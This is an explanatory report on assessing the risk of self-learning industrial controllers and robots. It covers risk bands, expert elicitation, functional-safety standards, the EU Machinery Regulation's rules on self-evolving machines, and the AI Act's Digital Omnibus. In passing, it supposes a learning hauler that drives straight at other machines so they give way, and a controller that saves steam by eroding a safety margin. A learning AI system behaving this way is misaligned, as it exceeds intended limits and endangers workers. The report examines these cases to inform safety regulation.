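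The bands are far too coarse for a plant. One death with a yearly probability anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ scores 0, so the column's risk could rise ninefold without changing its level. The likelihood table also has a gap between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹², where ABB's estimate of 10⁻⁹ fires a year would fall. The pathways and the log are well suited to a plant. For the column, the log could list "the controller can't change the trip" and "peak pressures follow the old pattern", with a person responsible for checking each. The tool was an early version in its first user tests, so there is little evidence yet of how consistently different teams would use it.

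*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two ways to model catastrophic risks from general AI systems, mainly from deliberate misuse. Scenario-based estimates take selected chains of events and multiply how often each chain starts by the probability of each step and the size of the harm, using random sampling to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result. A Bayesian network models how defences and many other interdependent factors determine whether the risk crosses a threshold. Scenarios show which step to block, while a network handles dependence better but needs more numbers. Developers of both approaches helped write the paper, which doesn't test either against real outcomes.

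Several of the workshop's points apply directly to a plant. Scenario totals, like those from fault trees, omit any scenario nobody thought of, so they are best read as lower bounds. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is harder to check in larger models, since ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related. The participants expected to need several models, and agreement among the models on which safeguard helps most may be more useful than agreement on the total. The participants also wanted updates whenever the evidence changes, not only on a schedule.

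A model of an AI-enabled catastrophe is hard to validate because nobody can check it against past catastrophes. This difficulty applies only partly to the column, because its owner can compare predicted and actual alarms every month.

Language models might also stand in for scarce experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that they gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. Jackson and colleagues worry about circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of AI. That is less of a problem for a pressure controller, unless the controller is built on a language model. Like human experts, language models would need seed questions about columns, but their training data may include the answers.

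### Should anyone give a number?

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. Some analysts would still give a single best estimate. An owner who declines to buy a better safety trip is acting as if the risk were below some level. Stating a number at least lets others challenge that assumption and compare the trip with other ways to spend the money.

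The same probability can reflect very different states of knowledge. An estimate of 0.005 that an update is harmful could come from 1,000 past updates, five of them harmful. It could also be the average of two equally credible theories, one giving 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. After 300 more harmless updates, the estimate based on records falls only to about 0.004, while the average of the theories, reweighted by the new evidence, falls to about 0.0006. Further testing is therefore worth much more in the second case.

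A range shows this kind of doubt. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event suggests precision that nobody has. Conservative Bayesian inference similarly allows for every prior that fits what an assessor can defend. But ranges widen quickly when analysts combine them. If each of the four factors in the column's estimate could be three times higher or lower, the result runs from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year. That whole range lies below HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, so it is precise enough for that comparison. The owner's limit of 10⁻⁶ falls inside the range, so someone has to decide how cautious to be. The ends of the range are also judgements, and an expert who can't defend 0.01 may find 0.003 and 0.03 just as hard to defend.

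Some decisions hardly need a probability estimate. Leveson would remove a hazard at the design stage without first estimating how likely it is. For example, a designer can choose a steam supply too weak to burst the vessel, whatever the controller does. This works well when the safeguard is cheap. But no owner can guard against everything, and an owner who plans for a loss of cooling but not for a meteorite strike has already judged the meteorite too unlikely to matter.

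Owners can often decide without settling the experts' disagreement by working out what probability would change their decision. Suppose a safeguard costs €50,000 and would prevent an accident costing €20 million. Counting only money, it is worth buying if the accident's probability over the plant's life is above 0.0025. If the experts' estimates run from 0.01 to 0.1, all of them are above that threshold, and the owner can buy the safeguard without waiting for the experts to agree. Estimates from 0.0005 to 0.05 fall on both sides of it, so the owner should find out what evidence would narrow the disagreement.

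## What do standards and laws require for machines that change themselves?

An owner can sometimes decide on a safeguard without settling the experts' disagreement, but a standard or law may already require one. Few standards or laws provide a way to calculate how often a machine that changes itself will cause harm. Most require fixed protection around the machine, limits on what it may change, or an outside assessor. The most specific rules described here are in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027.

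### Frameworks and safety standards

ISO 31000 sets out a process for managing any kind of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 applies that process to AI, and the US standards agency NIST offers a similar voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework. All three let an organization choose its own methods, so it could follow them without calculating a probability. Safety standards are stricter about the result and require engineers to keep reducing a risk until it is tolerable.

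| Document | What an assessor has to do | Method for probability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks to the organization's objectives, and keep reviewing them | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Do the same for AI systems | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern, map, measure and manage AI risks | None; the organization chooses its own measures |
| ISO 12100 | Define a machine's limits, find its hazards, then estimate and reduce the risks | A list of factors, such as how often people come near the hazard, but no formula |
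| IEC 61508 | Set a SIL for each safety function and show that the function achieves it | Formulas for random hardware failures |
| IEC 61511 | Do the same in process plants | Formulas for random hardware failures |

IEC 61508 has the most mathematics, but it doesn't specify which SIL a plant needs. Engineers have to work that out from the risk they are willing to tolerate, as the owner of the gas column did for the pressure trip. The formulas also don't cover a learned rule, because its faults are systematic.

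IEC 61511 covers safety functions like the column's trip. Its 2016 edition also limits what an assessor may assume about control systems that weren't built to the standard for safety systems. The assessor may not assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about 0.09 times a year. The column's assumed rate of 0.1 overpressures a year is just above this limit, so the rule allows it. The rule stops an owner from claiming that a controller almost never fails dangerously, but it doesn't show that a learning controller achieves even 0.1. The publisher VDE Verlag lists a 2026 version of the complete IEC 61511 series, which appeared on 30 June. The catalogue entry doesn't mention AI, so it gives no reason to think that the series now has rules for learning controllers.

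The revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, has led to a dispute about guards. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France argued in April that the new draft of the standard conflicts with the Machinery Regulation, which requires physical barriers. The draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocking guards are impractical. Some participants thought guards should not be the only way to comply, but the group broadly agreed that the draft needs to change. The outcome matters for robots and vehicles that work among people, because the alternative to a physical barrier is often a sensor and software that must recognize a person.

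### Three uses of AI around a safety function

A technical report known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three ways to use AI. On the gas column, they would look like this:

- **AI performs the safety function.** A learned model decides when to shut off the steam.
- **AI controls the equipment, and a conventional safety function protects it.** This is the column as described so far.
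- **AI helps to design the safety function.** An engineer uses AI to write the trip's logic, which stays the same once the trip is in service.

The evidence engineers need depends on how AI is used. When a conventional trip provides the protection, they can mostly rely on established methods, as long as the trip is independent of the controller. When AI performs the safety function, they have to show that the model itself is reliable enough. When AI only helps with the design, they can check the finished logic like any other program.

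The technical report warns that continuous learning undermines this checking, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Learning can also favour common conditions over rare but dangerous ones. Suppose the column loses its cooling in one hour out of 10,000, and the model learns only from its last 1,000 hours. There is about a 90% chance that those hours include no loss of cooling, so the model could get better at everyday control but worse at handling the emergency.

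TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify further methods that would provide the missing evidence. For class III, nobody has yet identified such methods. A frozen model with a narrow task might fit class II. A safety function that rewrites its own rule every night would probably be in class III, since each night's changes could invalidate the previous day's checks.

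These classes determine which software the draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the page on Part 1 of the draft from BSI, the British standards body, the draft applies on its own to class I software and in combination with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440 to class II software. It provides no such way to cover class III software, although engineers can still apply a SIL to the hardware that runs it. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer for a learning safety function, even though the function as a whole had no SIL.

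Neither the third edition of IEC 61508 nor TS 22440 was final at the latest recorded stage. Voting on Part 1 of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's entry for the new edition (2026) still listed it as in development. The second edition, from 2010, applies until the third replaces it. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing TS 22440. Comments on its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence – Functional Safety and AI – Part 3*, closed on 10 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer engineers with class II software to requirements in TS 22440 that could still change.

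### What a manufacturer has to foresee

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It covers equipment with a drive system and at least one moving part, such as a robot arm or a driverless hauler in a quarry. It excludes aircraft, ships, most road vehicles, and high-voltage switchgear and transformers. The gas column is mainly a pressure vessel, so the regulation is more relevant to the robots and haulers.

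The regulation requires manufacturers to assess the probability and severity of possible injuries before they sell a machine. For machines that learn, the assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at that time from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Manufacturers therefore have to assess versions of the software that don't exist yet. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method for doing this or set an acceptable probability of injury.

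Suppose a hauler learns to take shorter routes. The manufacturer intended this, so the assessment has to cover foreseeable hazards such as driving closer to places where people walk. Now suppose the hauler also learns that other machines give way if it drives straight at them. Nobody intended this, so a strict reader might say it was not an intended evolution, even if an engineer could have predicted it. A broader reading would include it, because the manufacturer intended the hauler to learn faster routes and this is one way to drive faster. The broader reading makes more sense for safety, because under the strict one a manufacturer could avoid the duty by describing the purpose of the learning very narrowly.

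Neither reading covers what nobody could have foreseen. The regulation also doesn't specify how thoroughly a manufacturer has to look. A team that draws the whole control structure and examines each unsafe action will foresee more than a team that fills in a short checklist, so "foreseeable" has to mean more than what the manufacturer happened to think of.

A related rule covers "substantial modifications" after the sale. These are physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. The definition doesn't specify who has to make the change. If a hauler's own learning counts, an unforeseen change could require a new safety assessment even though no person modified the machine. Otherwise, neither rule might cover such a change.

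The assessment also has to include risks from interactions between machines, but only when the machines serve the same end and are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. A quarry's haulers, loaders and crushers would normally qualify if one system coordinates them, but two companies' vehicles that only share a road or a charging station probably would not. Emergent behaviour can arise in either case, so the duty does not cover some systems of systems in which it can occur.

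### Limits on learning

The regulation's rules for control systems rely less on foresight. A machine's settings and rules must not be changed by the machine or its operators, even during learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

Much depends on how likely an injury must be for "could" to apply. Almost any change to a robot's speed could contribute to an injury in some circumstances, so a very strict reading would ban most useful learning. It is more workable to treat the robot like the column's nightly controller, by fixing limits on its speed, force and movement and assessing everything within them once. This works for a robot's reach, which is easy to define, but it is harder for a fleet in which each vehicle stays within its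 own limits and the danger comes from how the vehicles interact.

Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must also record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep that data for a year. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Both records are meant to help manufacturers show authorities that a machine complies.

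One year of data is enough to investigate a recent accident but usually not to estimate a failure rate. If a safety function faces 0.1 demands a year, there is a 90% chance that a year's record from one machine contains no demands. A fleet of 30 machines would produce about three demands a year, so it would take about 100 years to collect the 299 failure-free demands that support a probability of failure below 0.01. Owners who want statistical evidence therefore need to keep records for longer than the minimum and add simulated demands.

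### When an outside assessor is compulsory

Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but six categories in Part A of the regulation's first annex must have third-party assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary. Two of the six are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. The assessor is a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to check products.

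Under the regulation, a category belongs in Part A, which requires outside assessment, if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four conditions. One is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new technologies. Another is a lack of harmonised standards, which are European standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply with the law. The other two concern repeated accidents and repeated misuse of standards. Learning safety systems fit the first two conditions well, so outside assessment can be required before any accidents happen.

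Outside assessment is a sensible response to epistemic uncertainty, although it doesn't remove it. An article in the German accident insurers' magazine, DGUV Forum (2025), argues that classical methods can't rigorously prove that AI systems are safe, because tiny changes in conditions can alter the systems' behavior. A notified body faces the same difficulty as the manufacturer, but it can still catch careless work and missing evidence. Because it isn't selling the machine, it also has less reason than the manufacturer to be optimistic, although the manufacturer pays its fee.

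The Commission can move a category between the two parts of the annex, so better standards and methods could one day make outside assessment of learning safety systems optional. Accident data will probably not show soon whether that change is justified. The Commission's contractor studying accidents reported that national data are inconsistent and have limited detail, and the study focuses on accidents at work. Participants in the expert group also wanted to know in each case whether the machine had been at fault.

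Compulsory assessment applies only to learning systems that perform a safety function, so a robot's optimizer doesn't need it if a conventional device protects people. When a learning safety system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The manufacturer remains responsible for checking how the safety system interacts with the rest of the machine, and emergent behaviour would appear in those interactions.

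According to the same sheets, a type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years. A safety system that updated itself every night would go through about 1,825 versions in that time. A certificate for such a system would make sense only if the notified body had assessed the limits on what the system can learn, as well as the version it tested.

### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers frozen models, because their behaviour comes from learning even if the learning has stopped. On this view, the difficulty of predicting a neural network's behaviour matters more than when its training took place. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit from a broad definition. But its argument has some force, because a frozen model can fail in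 ways that nobody anticipated, and uncertainty in the assessment methods is one of the regulation's grounds for outside scrutiny.

*Legal and technical analysis of the new Machinery Regulation* (Boy and Juncker, 2024) has a chapter on control systems that treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as distinct properties. If both are necessary, learning alone is not enough. Stefano Boy now chairs the group of national authorities that police the machinery market. The German accident insurers' organization DGUV also distinguishes systems that stop learning from those that continue in use, and it insists that continuous learning must not dangerously affect safety functions.

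The regulation's wording fits the narrower reading somewhat better. It refers to a machine's "learning phase", to rules the machine generates, and to how its behaviour evolves after sale. These phrases would add little if every trained model counted as self-evolving. But the regulation also covers "partially" self-evolving behaviour, which it does not define.

No official guidance has settled the question. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation, and on 5 November 2026 its expert group endorsed four chapters, on cybersecurity, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by an Austrian safety software company, reports that the drafting group had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

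The answer matters less for some products, such as devices that detect people, because they are already in Part B of the annex. A manufacturer of a Part B product can avoid outside assessment only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The table shows how this applies to devices around a robot arm, assuming the manufacturer sells each detection device separately.

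| System | Outside assessment |
|---|---|
| Optimizer that keeps learning the arm's movements, with separate conventional protection | Not required because of the learning |
| Camera device that stops the arm when it sees a person, and keeps learning | Compulsory |
| The same device with a frozen model | Compulsory on the broad reading; on the narrow reading, compulsory unless harmonised standards fully cover it |
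| Conventional light curtain | Required only if the manufacturer doesn't fully apply suitable harmonised standards |

Suitable AI standards may take some time. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies for new ones on self-evolving machines and learning safety components. At the April meeting, participants worried that existing standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. Until standards fully cover those requirements, the frozen camera device is likely to need a notified body whichever reading is correct. The reading still affects other duties, such as the one-year record of safety decisions.

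### The Digital Omnibus

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act, with stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. As first adopted, the act would have applied those rules directly to AI safety components in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the act where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly.

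The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states' governments. These rules must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Monitoring after sale may matter most for a self-optimizing machine, because the machine may have changed itself between the manufacturer's tests and an injury.

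Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The Omnibus cites the specific nature of machinery as a reason for keeping its requirements in one law, and it requires protection consistent with the AI Act. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote covered many other measures, so it doesn't show how much support the machinery change had. McGinley (2026), in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, describes machinery as a sticking point in the negotiations.

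The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that the change leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards until as late as August 2028. Writing in Social Europe, it imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and the Omnibus itself lists several. It also argues that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace one.

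The objection about timing is weaker than it appears, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI requirements no later than those products do. Either way, the Machinery Regulation's own limits on learning will apply from January 2027. They include the record of safety decisions. That record might not help the forklift driver, since it is kept for the authorities and a frozen model may not need one.

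ETUC's concern about content is harder to answer because nobody yet knows how fully the new requirements will match the AI Act, which has binding rules on matters such as training data. If the Commission adopts these requirements late, the high-risk rules will apply to other products while machinery still has no equivalent. The rules that the Commission has yet to adopt will therefore determine whether the change simplifies the law without weakening it.

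### When an optimizer counts as a safety component

The Omnibus also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. An optimizer intended only to save energy therefore has no safety function. ETUC worries that further narrowing could exclude systems such as the forklift's brake, but the current definition includes a brake intended to prevent collisions.

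An optimizer can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation before the Omnibus became law, gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if a malfunction could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst its failure could cause is a cold house or a higher bill. To be high-risk, the system must also belong to a product that requires third-party assessment, or be such a product itself.

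This test depends on whether something has failed, so it fits self-optimization poorly. The draft guidelines count drift and incorrect outputs as failures, but a controller that saves steam by using up a safety margin may be doing what its designers asked. The Machinery Regulation handles this case better because it prohibits hazardous changes whether or not anything has malfunctioned.

The AI Act could apply more directly to the invented column than to a robot. Pressure equipment remains in the part of the act where the high-risk rules apply in full from August 2028. If the column requires third-party assessment and a fault in its learning controller could endanger people, the controller could be high-risk even though it only saves steam. A reliable, independent trip would strengthen the argument that a controller fault doesn't endanger anyone, but the draft guidelines give no probability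 threshold for accepting that argument.
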